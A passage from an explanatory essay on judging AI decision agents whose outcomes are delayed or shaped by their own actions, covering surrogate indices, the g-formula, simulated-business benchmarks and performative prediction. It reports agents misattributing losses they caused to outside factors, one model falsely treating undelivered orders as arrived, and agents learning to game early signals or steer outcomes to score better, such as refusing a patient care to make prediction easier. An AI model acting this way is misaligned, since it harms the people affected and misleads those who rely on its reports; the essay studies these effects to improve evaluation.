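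The results apply to small prompting projects, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind the models of 2026. The final outcome was also a reviewer's opinion rather than later use of the method. But the same design could test a newer agent. The agent would score every idea in advance, researchers would carry out a random selection of them, and the evaluator would check whether the ideas with high scores turned out better.

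### AI systems that judge research ideas

More recent work has mostly studied how AI systems generate ideas, not whether they can choose projects that will succeed. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), for example, compares the mix of ideas from language models with the mix in published papers. It also cites evidence that models' judgments need to be checked against people's, and that their reviews of papers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty. If the same model chose the projects and graded the results, its grades might reflect the same preferences as its choices.

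Si and colleagues suggest training "proxy reward models" to estimate how effective an idea would be before anyone carries it out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps the reasoning behind research papers, lists this among the challenges their study left open. Published papers are an obvious source of training data, but they have selective labels, because they report results only for ideas that somebody chose to pursue and managed to publish.

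Some people want funders to use AI anyway. *Breaking the gatekeepers* (2025), an opinion piece, predicts that AI will revolutionise scientific funding and criticises the present system for favouring established researchers and safe projects. That may be a fair criticism of human reviewers, but it isn't evidence that an AI system would choose better.

### Why a hit rate can't show skill

A portfolio's hit rate is the share of funded projects that succeed. If an agent funds 20 projects and 12 succeed, its hit rate is 60%. To judge whether the agent chose well, the funder needs to know how the rejected projects would have done with the same support. The table gives invented success rates for the funded and rejected projects, with and without a grant.

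| | With a grant | Without a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Projects the agent chose | 60% | 50% |
| Projects the agent rejected | 40% | 10% |

The funder's own records contain only the 60%. If it follows up the rejected applicants, it will also learn the 10%, and may be tempted to treat the 50-point gap as the agent's skill. But the gap has two parts:

60 − 10 = (60 − 40) + (40 − 10)

The first bracket, 20 points, is the agent's skill at choosing projects that succeed when funded. The second, 30 points, is how much a grant would have raised the rejected projects' success rate. If those projects would also have succeeded 60% of the time with a grant, the agent would have no selection skill, but the funder's records would be the same. The funder can estimate their success rate with a grant only by funding some of them, preferably a random sample.

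Even an agent that is good at picking successes may not serve the funder's aims, because the best prospects may gain the least from help, as with the ECMO patients. In this example, 20 grants to the chosen projects produce only two extra successes, while 20 grants to rejected projects would have produced six. To find this out, the funder would also have to withhold grants from some of the agent's choices, which is harder to justify.

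A milder option is to randomise among candidates who seem equally good. *Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients* suggests that institutions could list scientists of similar calibre and draw some of the winners at random. This would show how an award affects such scientists, but it would reveal little about whether the agent can tell strong candidates from weak ones, because the draw leaves out the weak ones.

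The rejected projects also need the same budget, staff and patience as the chosen ones. If a laboratory's managers know which projects the agent rejected, they may assign them to junior staff and stop them after the first setback, as in the example of the two methods. The agent would then appear skilled because people trusted its choices. Si and colleagues avoided this by hiding the source of each idea from the researchers and reviewers.

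The choice of outcome matters too. If one rejected project in 100 would lead to a breakthrough, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none, so the funder would learn almost nothing by counting breakthroughs. A method's success in an independent test is a more practical outcome because it is more common, depends less on the funder's reputation, and can be measured sooner. However, a method that passes may still turn out to be unimportant.

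## What a long delay adds

Many of the outcomes described so far took a long time to arrive: six months for a coma patient, 26 months for a Mexican cardholder, eight years for a Dutch grant winner. Such delays make an agent harder to judge in three ways. Later decisions about the same case also affect its outcome. The agent's owners may replace it before the results come in. And evaluators who can't wait rely on early signals, which the agent can change too.

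### Two dozen updates before the first verdict

A lender might release a new version of its agent every month and judge each version by how many of the borrowers it approved default within 24 months. The current version also manages existing accounts, so it can change the terms of loans that earlier versions approved.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Version 1 approves 1,000 borrowers and sets their credit limits |
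| July 2027 | Version 7 raises the limit for half of them |
| March 2028 | Version 15 offers easier terms to those who have fallen behind |
| January 2029 | The lender counts the defaults, with version 25 now running |
| January 2031 | Version 25's own first borrowers reach 24 months |

If no later version had changed these accounts, 100 of the 1,000 borrowers would have defaulted. The higher limits caused another 30 defaults and the easier terms prevented 20, so the lender counts 110. If it attributes them all to version 1, it judges that version partly on limits that version 7 set. If it instead attributes each default to the version running when the borrower stopped paying, it blames later versions for defaults that version 7's limits caused.

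The result now depends on a sequence of actions, written Y(a₁, a₂, …, a₂₄) in the notation of potential outcomes. Even with only two possible actions a month, there are 2²⁴ sequences, or nearly 17 million, and the lender sees the result of only one.

By January 2029, the lender has a result for version 1 and none for the 24 versions that followed. The old result may still be useful if the agent hasn't changed much. The lender can run version 25 on the 2027 applications and find the borrowers it would have given the same limit as version 1 did. Their outcomes are evidence about both versions, although they also reflect whatever the versions in between did.

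Online platforms have a similar problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. According to the paper, many long experiments test a product that engineers keep updating, so the result reflects a series of changes. For the lender, such an experiment could show whether using the agent for two years was worthwhile, but not whether the latest version is any good. The paper lists the long-term effect of the final version as an open question.

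### Early signals in place of final outcomes

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that evaluators use in place of a final outcome they don't yet know. The simplest surrogate is a short-term version of the same outcome, such as missed payments after three months in place of default after 24 months.

Judging a change by its short-term results often works. In 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months in 95% of cases. Most of the workshop's participants thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions, though Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce. In one of the exceptions they describe, Facebook took a random group of users and switched off some of the ranking rules that demote clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month these users were more active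 than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into one prediction of the final outcome. Their method uses older records that contain both early and final outcomes, and a new experiment that has only early outcomes so far:

1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts the final outcome Y from the early outcomes S and facts known beforehand, X. The prediction, μ(S, X), is the surrogate index.
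2. In the experiment, assign the action A at random and measure S.
3. Calculate μ(S, X) for every case in the experiment.
4. Compare the averages:

estimated effect = average μ(S, X) where A = 1 − average μ(S, X) where A = 0

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** the action is random, or as good as random among cases with the same X.
- **Surrogacy:** among cases with the same S and X, knowing the action doesn't help to predict Y.
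- **Comparability:** S and X predict Y in the same way in the older records and in the experiment.

Surrogacy requires the action to affect the final outcome only through the early outcomes the evaluator measures. As *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains, it also requires that nothing unmeasured affects both the early and final outcomes. For example, job insecurity can cause both an early missed payment and a later default. A model fitted to old loans will then overestimate how many defaults a lender can avoid by preventing early missed payments.

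Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job programme for welfare recipients in California. A randomised trial in Riverside had found that the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results, fitted the index on data from three other places, and tried to recover that figure from early data alone.

| Early data | Average effect on employment so far | Long-term effect estimated by the index |
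|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the effect over the first six quarters was nearly twice the long-term one. With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect, but with only one quarter it missed most of it. The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had nine years of results. Until the final outcomes arrive, nobody can tell from the data whether the assumptions hold. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data were compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

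### When the agent improves the signal by another route

The index can be badly wrong if an agent changes the early signal without changing the outcome it normally predicts. Suppose a lender checks each loan after six months to see whether the borrower is at least 60 days overdue. In its old records, 60% of borrowers who were that late defaulted within 24 months, compared with 5% of the others. In an experiment, the agent offers payment holidays to struggling borrowers in one of two randomly assigned groups of 1,000. Nothing is due during a holiday, so these borrowers can't fall further behind, but they still owe the money and just as many default in the end.

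| | No holidays | Holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue after six months | 200 | 40 |
| Defaults predicted by the index | 160 | 72 |
| Actual defaults within 24 months | 160 | 160 |

The holidays prevented no defaults, but the index implies that they prevented 88. The holidays moved 160 struggling borrowers into the group that is not overdue, where the old records imply a 5% risk. At that risk, 8 of the 160 would default, but 96 do.

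Athey and colleagues derive a formula for the error that comes from a failure of surrogacy. Leaving out X, it is

error = average of d(S) · e(S) · [1 − e(S)] / (e · [1 − e])

Here d(S) is the difference in final default rate between treated and untreated cases with the same early outcome, e(S) is the share of those cases that were treated, and e is the share treated in the whole experiment. In the example, d(S) is zero for overdue borrowers and about 9 percentage points for the rest, which accounts for 80 of the 88 defaults. The other eight arise because the old records contain no holidays, which violates comparability.

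More measurements can help. Athey and colleagues describe a clickbait advertisement that attracts clicks but no purchases, and suggest combining clicks with the time people spend on the website. The lender could likewise add the balance each borrower still owes. But if it has never offered holidays, it can't tell from its records how well the balance predicts default after a holiday.

An agent with many possible actions may also raise the early signal in ways that nobody thought to measure, especially if its training rewards that signal. Sigerson and colleagues describe "metric gaming" by people. A team notices that users who are active after 7 days are often still active after 60, so it starts sending a notification every 7 days. More users come back on day 7, but day-7 activity may no longer help much in predicting activity on day 60.

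Another difficulty is that an agent usually keeps acting after the early measurement. According to *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023), surrogate methods can't reliably capture the effect of a continuing treatment unless the experiment or the measurement of the surrogates is long.

Even so, a good index can be much better than a crude early target. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from an index matched those based on actual 18-month revenue after the first month. A policy that directly maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

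### Why adjusting for intermediate results can hide an effect

An analyst may try to isolate the effect of one decision in a series by comparing cases that were in the same position halfway through. This comparison can remove the effect it is meant to measure.

For example, a lender randomly gives 1,000 borrowers an ordinary credit limit and another 1,000 a high one. After 12 months, 100 borrowers in the ordinary group and 300 in the high-limit group have fallen behind. In both groups, half of those who are behind default by month 24, compared with 5% of the rest. That makes 95 defaults in the ordinary group and 185 in the high-limit group, so the high limit caused 90. But if the analyst compares only borrowers in the same position at month 12, the high limit seems to have no effect, because their default rates are the same in both groups. This comparison misses the 90 extra defaults because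 the high limit caused them by making more borrowers fall behind by month 12.

Ignoring the position at month 12 doesn't work either if a later version of the agent acts on it. Suppose that version restructures the loans of 80% of borrowers who are behind, and this cuts their risk of default from 50% to 20%. Across both groups, 20% of borrowers with restructured loans default, compared with 7% of everyone else. Restructuring looks harmful because only borrowers who are behind get it. So the analyst needs to adjust for the month-12 position to measure the effect of restructuring, but not to measure the full effect of the limit.

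The g-formula, which the statistician James Robins published in 1986, deals with both decisions together. Write A₁ for the credit limit, L for the borrower's position at month 12, A₂ for the later action and Y for default. Then

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σₗ P(L = l | A₁ = a₁) · E[Y | A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = a₂]

For each limit, the analyst finds the share of borrowers who reach each position at month 12. The analyst then multiplies each share by the default rate for borrowers with that limit and position who received the chosen later action, and adds up the results. L helps to predict what happens next, but the formula lets its distribution change with the limit, so the limit's effect stays in. In the example it gives these numbers of defaults per 1,000 borrowers:

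| Later policy | Ordinary limit | High limit | Extra defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructure no loans | 95 | 185 | 90 |
| Restructure 80% of loans that are behind | 71 | 113 | 42 |
| Restructure all loans that are behind | 65 | 95 | 30 |

The same high limit therefore causes 90, 42 or 30 extra defaults, depending on what later versions do. An evaluator judging whether version 1 chose its limits well has to state which later policy they are assuming.

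The calculation needs data on everything that influenced the later decision and also affects default. It also needs overlap in the later action. If the later version had restructured every loan that was behind, the lender could not have learned that half of those borrowers would otherwise have defaulted. With 24 monthly decisions, the analyst must repeat the calculation for each one, usually with statistical models whose errors can build up. Weighting methods can answer the same question, but they also need overlap.

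Related methods are designed to avoid the wait. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) links surrogates in a chain, where each period's results help predict the next period's and the last link predicts the final outcome. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects* instead uses a short experiment to learn how cases change over time, then projects that pattern forward. This works only if the pattern persists, and a lender may well break it by updating its agent every month.

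### Language model agents in simulated businesses

Researchers can avoid waiting years by having an agent run a simulated business. In an early example, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine. The models ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a daily fee of $2. Each model had five runs, each scored by the business's final net worth.

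The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for one person who did the task for five hours. But its worst run ended with $476. In its shortest run, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. These scores are now only of historical interest, but a lender that put the same model in charge of its loans in February 2025 would have to wait until February 2027 for its first 24-month default figures.

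Later tests include a version of Vending-Bench that covers a simulated year. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, a November 2026 preprint by Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, examines agents' decisions as well as their final results. The researchers work at Oro AI, which built the test.

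In their simulator, SMB Bench, a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days. It starts each morning with a fresh conversation and only its own notes as memory. Its choices have three kinds of delayed effect:

- When shelves are empty, the sales records don't show how much more customers would have bought.
- When the wholesaler delivers less than a restaurant or caterer ordered, the customer may order less for weeks afterwards.
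- Emergency purchases to fill these orders cost about 2.5 times the wholesale price and use up cash needed for other stock.

Each of six businesses appears in three versions that look identical on the first day. Short deliveries don't make customers order less later in the normal version, but they do in the customer-loss version. The supplier-shock version adds a supplier that becomes unreliable from day 21. The researchers ran 16 models three times on each of the 18 tasks and scored 859 runs. They also ran a simple program with a fixed buying rule. The table gives average profit per quarter for that program and some of the models.

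| Buyer | All tasks | Normal | Customer loss and supplier shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |

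Only the top three models beat the fixed rule on average. A program that encodes the practices of expert wholesalers made $10,795, more than any model. Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the fixed rule in normal quarters but lost money in the others.

The models often wrote down a problem without acting on it. In 107 of 136 cases where a model had recorded its own demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. Bansal and colleagues also examined 323 quarters in which short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 of them, the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the fall in orders, but it then protected all six restaurant and catering customers within three days in only 12 of those 69. The figure of 12 probably makes the models look worse than they were, since some had already protected most customers early in the quarter.

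Some models attributed results they had helped produce to outside causes. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to weak demand on day 33, and it didn't start protecting its customers until day 71. Grok 4.7 concluded that short deliveries did no harm in either of two twin businesses, but they did harm in one of them.

### What training changed

Bansal and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B. An earlier attempt had rewarded a model for each morning's onion order. The daily scores rose, but profit over 90 days fell. The daily reward was a surrogate that left out most of the ways an order affects profit. It encouraged large orders of a single product and did not account for the storage space, delivery costs and cash that all the products share.

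The later method used complete quarters. The researchers took another model's run, restored it to a morning between days 60 and 85, and let Qwen continue from there four times. They rewarded the continuations that ended with more profit than the original run.

The trained and untrained versions of Qwen each managed 12 quarters of a business that Qwen had not seen in training, under the same instructions. The trained version reversed its decisions to protect customers about once a quarter, compared with six times for the untrained version. It lost more than $10,000 in one quarter, while the untrained version did so in three. Its ability to recognise demand hidden by empty shelves hardly changed, so training seems to have made the model more consistent rather than more perceptive. It still lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained version. The difference of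 $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance.

To keep its promises to customers, the trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. The trained model often made these purchases when cheaper wholesale offers were available.

### Restarting from a saved state

Researchers can return the simulator to any morning, with the same stock, cash, customers and future random events, and try a different action, so they can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for a single case. Bansal and colleagues did this for 50 occasions when GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should order more stock. The models had followed their own advice only eight times. When the researchers replayed these episodes with the orders placed, the value of the business at the end of the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

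Restarting can also separate the effects of successive versions of an agent. An evaluator could keep version 1's decisions up to day 60 and let several later versions continue from there. Differences between the final results would then come from the later versions or from randomness in the models, which repeated runs can average out. To measure the effect of the first decision, the evaluator could restart from day 1, change that decision, and use the same agent afterwards.

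The answers hold only for the simulation. The researchers decided how strongly customers react to short deliveries and chose tasks in which delayed effects matter. If real customers are more forgiving than the simulated ones, a policy that performs best in the simulation could waste money in a real business.

A real lender can restore its database from a backup, but it can't return a borrower to her circumstances on the day it raised her limit. She has since spent the money and may have changed jobs or borrowed elsewhere. The closest the lender can come is a randomised experiment like the Turkish bank's, which estimates the average effect of a higher limit but not the effect on this borrower.

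## What happens when an agent is retrained or rewarded on outcomes it shaped

A lender that releases a new version of its agent every month trains each version on loans that earlier versions approved and priced, so their decisions have already affected the training data. Developers use such data in two main ways. They can retrain the agent by fitting it to the newest outcomes as if earlier versions had not influenced them, or reward it by keeping whatever behaviour scored best in use. The two methods can change an agent's behaviour in opposite directions, even in the same setting.

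### A forecast that moves its own target

Consider a borrower who would have a 60% chance of default if nobody made a forecast. An agent forecasts a chance f, the lender acts on it, and the true chance moves part of the way towards the forecast:

q = αf + (1 − α)p

Here p is the chance without a forecast (0.6), α is the strength of the influence, and q is the resulting chance. If α = 0.5, q is halfway between p and the forecast, so a forecast of 0.9 makes q 0.75. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calls this pattern drift.

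Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues built their general theory of such situations on four ideas:

- The **distribution map** links each model to the data that follow from using it. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the resulting distribution of cases and outcomes. In the example, the model is the single number f, and D(f) is a default with chance q.
- **Performative risk** is a model's average error on the data that its own use produces: PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ), where z is a case with its outcome and ℓ is the error.
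- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would have had a lower error on the data it produced: θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ_PS).
- A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest error when each model faces the data that it would itself produce: θ_PO minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ).

An owner can test whether a model is stable by retraining it on ordinary records and checking whether it changes. Optimality is harder to establish because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, it depends on how every other model would have done on data nobody has collected. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

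### Where retraining leads

Retraining sets the next forecast to the default rate that followed the last one. If the agent's first forecast is 0.9, the next three are 0.75, 0.675 and 0.6375, and the distance to 0.6 halves each time. A forecast of 0.6 is stable, because the default rate that follows it is also 0.6 and retraining changes nothing.

Retraining converges in this way if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model, compared with how steeply the error rises around the best fit. The theorem by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues states the condition as

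εβ/γ < 1

where ε is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, β is how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope that training follows, and γ is how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum. Each retraining then leaves at most εβ/γ of the previous distance to the stable point. For squared error in the example, β and γ are both 2 and ε equals α, so the fraction is 0.5. The theorem also requires a smooth error function, and the paper shows that retraining can fail to settle if any of its assumptions fails.

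Convergence can still take years. The forecast comes within one percentage point of 0.6 after five retrainings. A lender that waits 24 months before each retraining to observe defaults would need ten years.

### Why rewarding accuracy rewards a push

Now suppose the lender rewards the agent for low squared error instead. The expected squared error of a forecast has two parts:

expected error = q(1 − q) + (q − f)²

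The first part is small when the event is nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. The second part is the squared gap between the forecast and the event's actual probability. A forecast of 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.24 + 0 = 0.24. A forecast of 1.0 raises the chance of default to 0.8 and gets a penalty of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. This forecast overstates the risk by 20 percentage points but scores better because it makes default more predictable.

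The forecast of 1.0 is optimal here but not stable. If the lender retrained the agent on the resulting defaults, its forecasts would fall to 0.8, then 0.7, and back towards 0.6. Rewarding the agent for accuracy would push them up again.

The size of the incentive depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. The table uses Chan's formula for the best-scoring forecast, again with p = 0.6.

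| Influence (α) | Where retraining ends | Forecast with the lowest error | Chance of default under that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 62% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 80% |

When a forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the stable and optimal forecasts are almost the same. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove a general version of this result: the distance between the two is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the error can change per unit of change in the data. For α = 0.5, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4.

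Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk: learning, which means fitting current conditions better, and steering, which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. Suppose the lender's current forecast is 0.6. Switching to 1.0 would raise the error on current data from 0.24 to 0.40, but it would also change the data, which would lower the error from 0.40 to 0.20. The net improvement of 0.04 would come entirely from steering, because the new forecast fits current conditions worse.

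Whether steering helps anyone depends on the event. The forecast of 1.0 causes 20 more defaults per 100 borrowers if the event is default, but 20 more recoveries per 100 patients if the event is recovery from an illness. The squared error is 0.20 in both cases, so it doesn't measure welfare. Stability doesn't measure welfare either, since the lender's forecast is stable at 0.6 even though a cheaper loan might have cut defaults to 30%.

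A stable forecast can even be the least accurate one available. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.75, retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5 from any starting point. That forecast has an error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast, while forecasting either 0 or 1 would give an error of only 0.125. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that the gap between the only stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily large. The calibrated but uninformative forecaster that Perdomo describes is a more extreme example, with an error of 0.25 when always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 would give an error of 0.01.

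### When the agent acts at a threshold

In the lending example, a small change in the forecast has a small effect. When an agent treats everyone above a threshold, a small change can have a large effect if it moves the forecast across that threshold. The hospital with the heart attack model has 500 high-risk patients, of whom 40% have a heart attack without the preventive drug and 15% with it. Suppose the hospital gives the drug to patients with a predicted risk above 20%, sees a similar group each year, and retrains the model on the latest year's records.

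| Year | Predicted risk | Drug given | Heart attacks in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 75 |
| 2 | 15% | No | 200 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 75 |
| 4 | 15% | No | 200 |

The predictions never settle, because any prediction above 20% leads to a rate of 15%, and any lower one leads to a rate of 40%. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analysed repeated updates of a risk score that guides treatment. They found that the scores may swing between two values in this way or settle at values that account for their own effect, and they considered neither result desirable.

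Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that randomising between models always makes stability possible, however people respond to the predictions. They prove that a random mixture of the models produced by any "no-regret" algorithm is stable. The average error of such an algorithm is eventually no worse than that of the best fixed model on the same data. They cite Wisconsin public schools as an example of a threshold. The schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, and the graduation rate jumps at that point.

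If the hospital retrained on all its past records rather than the latest year's, the predicted risk would end up sometimes just above 20% and sometimes just below. The observed rate would average 20% only if patients got the drug in four years out of five, since 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%. No other fixed prediction would fit those records better than 20%, so this mix of years with and without the drug is stable. But the group would have an average of 100 heart attacks a year, compared with 75 if the hospital always gave the drug.

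Another difficulty is the number of models an owner has to deploy. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their new method needs roughly d · log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted error. With the earlier method, the number of deployments grows as a power of 1/ε.

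That is a large saving for a platform that learns the result of each release within days, but a lender would gain less. For a model with ten parameters and a permitted error of 0.01, d · log(1/ε) is about 46. If each deployment took 24 months to judge, the process would last about 90 years, even ignoring the factors that the formula leaves out.

### Hospital records that contain the model's own effects

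Hospitals often retrain a model when its accuracy declines. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this practice using 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, they found that retraining can help at first by adapting a model to new conditions, but can then make it worse. Effective treatment weakens the link between a patient's early signs and the outcome, and the retrained model learns the weaker link.

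The simulation also covered new models built while an older one was in use. Suppose 100 patients show early signs of sepsis, and 40 would die without prompt care. An existing sepsis model alerts the staff, who treat all 100, and 10 die. A new model trained on these outcomes to predict death will estimate a 10% risk for patients with the same signs. If the staff use the new model to decide whom to see first, the sepsis patients may wait behind others with a true risk of 20%.

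In the third scenario, a hospital uses two models at once, and acting on one model's predictions makes the other's out of date. Vaid recommends that health systems record which patients' care was influenced by a model. Developers can then include the treatment when they fit the next model, as long as some flagged patients went without it. The simulation shows that these problems can arise but doesn't measure how often they do.

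*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a model can also corrupt the recorded outcomes. Suppose a diagnostic model wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, and doctors accept half of these mistakes and record the disease. Developers then retrain the model on similar patients. The new version repeats the mistakes that doctors recorded, which affect 5% of healthy patients, and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest, so it now flags 14.5% of healthy patients. If this cycle continues, the rate levels off at about 18%.

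When an agent records its own diagnoses, no doctor rejects any of its mistakes. The share of healthy patients it flags rises from 10% to 19%, then to 27%, and eventually approaches 100%. An evaluator who compared its flags with the recorded diagnoses would find no false alarms.

### Measuring the feedback from successive versions

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) also shows how to calculate the strength of the influence from two successive retrainings, provided the outcome is a fixed signal plus a constant multiple, α, of the forecast. In the lending example, the first retraining lowered the forecast by 0.15 (from 0.9 to 0.75) and the second by 0.075, so α is 0.075 / 0.15 = 0.5. The part of the default rate that doesn't depend on the forecast is 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.3, and dividing it by 1 − α gives the stable forecast, 0.6. The lender can therefore switch to the stable forecast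 after two retrainings instead of waiting for five.

Hardt points out that the method breaks down if conditions change between retrainings. Suppose a stronger economy lowers p from 0.6 to 0.5 after the first retraining. The second retraining then gives a forecast of 0.625 instead of 0.675. The same calculation then gives an α of about 0.83 and a stable forecast of zero, as if the lender's forecasts had caused all the defaults.

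Hardt also studies cases where predictions influence outcomes so strongly that ordinary retraining never settles. For example, a video platform may feature videos that it predicts people will watch for longer, and featuring them increases viewing. If each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of actual viewing, retraining produces ever larger predictions. Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty on large predictions makes them settle at values proportional to each video's own appeal.

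The ranking is then right, but the predicted viewing times can be far off. With one choice of penalty, a video that people would watch for one minute on its own appeal is predicted to get two minutes but gets four. Even the ranking can be wrong if the platform's influence differs between videos. With the same penalty, a video that people would watch for two minutes on its own appeal, and that gains nothing from placement, is predicted to get one minute, so it ranks below the first. A decision agent probably faces this problem often, since treatments and loan terms affect some people much more than others.

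An owner may also want to know whether results from a pilot will hold elsewhere. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses German labour market records from 1975 to 2017 to study a model that predicts long-term unemployment. Job centres give scarce training places to people at high predicted risk, which may help them find work sooner. The paper derives limits on how much worse the model could do across the country than in a pilot region such as Bavaria. The more people job centres send to training because of the predictions, the looser these limits become. The limits allow for the worst case, in which people in the pilot behave as predicted and the wider population does the opposite, so the actual error may be much smaller.

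### Predicting the result of each action

In many decisions, the agent's influence runs only through the action it takes. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study this simpler case. They assume that a decision can change a person's outcome but not the person's recorded features or the mix of people who arrive. The outcome then depends on a fixed function of the features x and the action a. In the notation of potential outcomes, this is

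p*(x, a) = P(Y(a) = 1 | x)

An agent that estimates this function doesn't have to keep adjusting as its own actions change the outcomes, because it predicts the result of each action separately. Its owner can then choose an action to suit any goal. In the earlier example of 1,000 borrowers, 10% default at 20% interest and 14% at 30% interest. A lender could use these same predictions to choose the lower rate if it wanted the fewest defaults, or the higher rate if it wanted the most profit.

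Kim and Perdomo prove that a single predictor can serve many such objectives, even conflicting ones, without retraining for each. They call it a performative omnipredictor. Its recommendations must do about as well as the best rule in a chosen set of decision rules, but the predictor needn't match p* exactly. Their training method requires data with randomly assigned actions.

Rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts can encourage it to choose worse outcomes that are easier to predict. Suppose an agent controls admissions to intensive care, and a patient has a 50% chance of survival if admitted and a 5% chance if refused. Even a forecast that gives the correct probability has an expected squared error of 0.25 if she is admitted, but only about 0.05 if she is refused, so the agent would earn more reward by refusing her.

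### How an agent can learn to steer

An agent can come to steer outcomes without anyone designing it to. In the lending example, retraining treats the default rate as independent of the forecast. When the forecast is 0.6, the default rate is also 0.6, so retraining can't improve the fit. But suppose the developers deploy three versions to separate groups of borrowers, with forecasts of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, and the errors are 0.245, 0.240 and 0.235. The developers keep the version with the lowest error, try small variations on it, and repeat the process until the forecast reaches 1.0. This process selects for an agent that causes defaults, even though the developers measured only accuracy.

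*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs, such as a recommender system that alters its users' tastes or drives some users away. It uses simple tests to check whether a learner exploits such changes when its designers intended it to improve only its immediate results. Adding meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts the learner according to its performance, could make the learner start exploiting them. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, also failed the tests in some cases.

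Changing how developers train an agent can therefore change whether it steers, even if the stated goal stays the same. The experiments used toy environments, so they don't show how common this is in deployed agents. To prevent steering, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment so that a learner wouldn't benefit from changes it had made earlier. A lender could try this by rotating its agents between separate groups of borrowers, but only if it has several agents and the groups don't affect one another.

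### Changing the way forecasts earn their score

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score if it can't affect the outcome. Chan proves that under drift, no strictly proper rule makes the honest forecast p the best choice, unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1.

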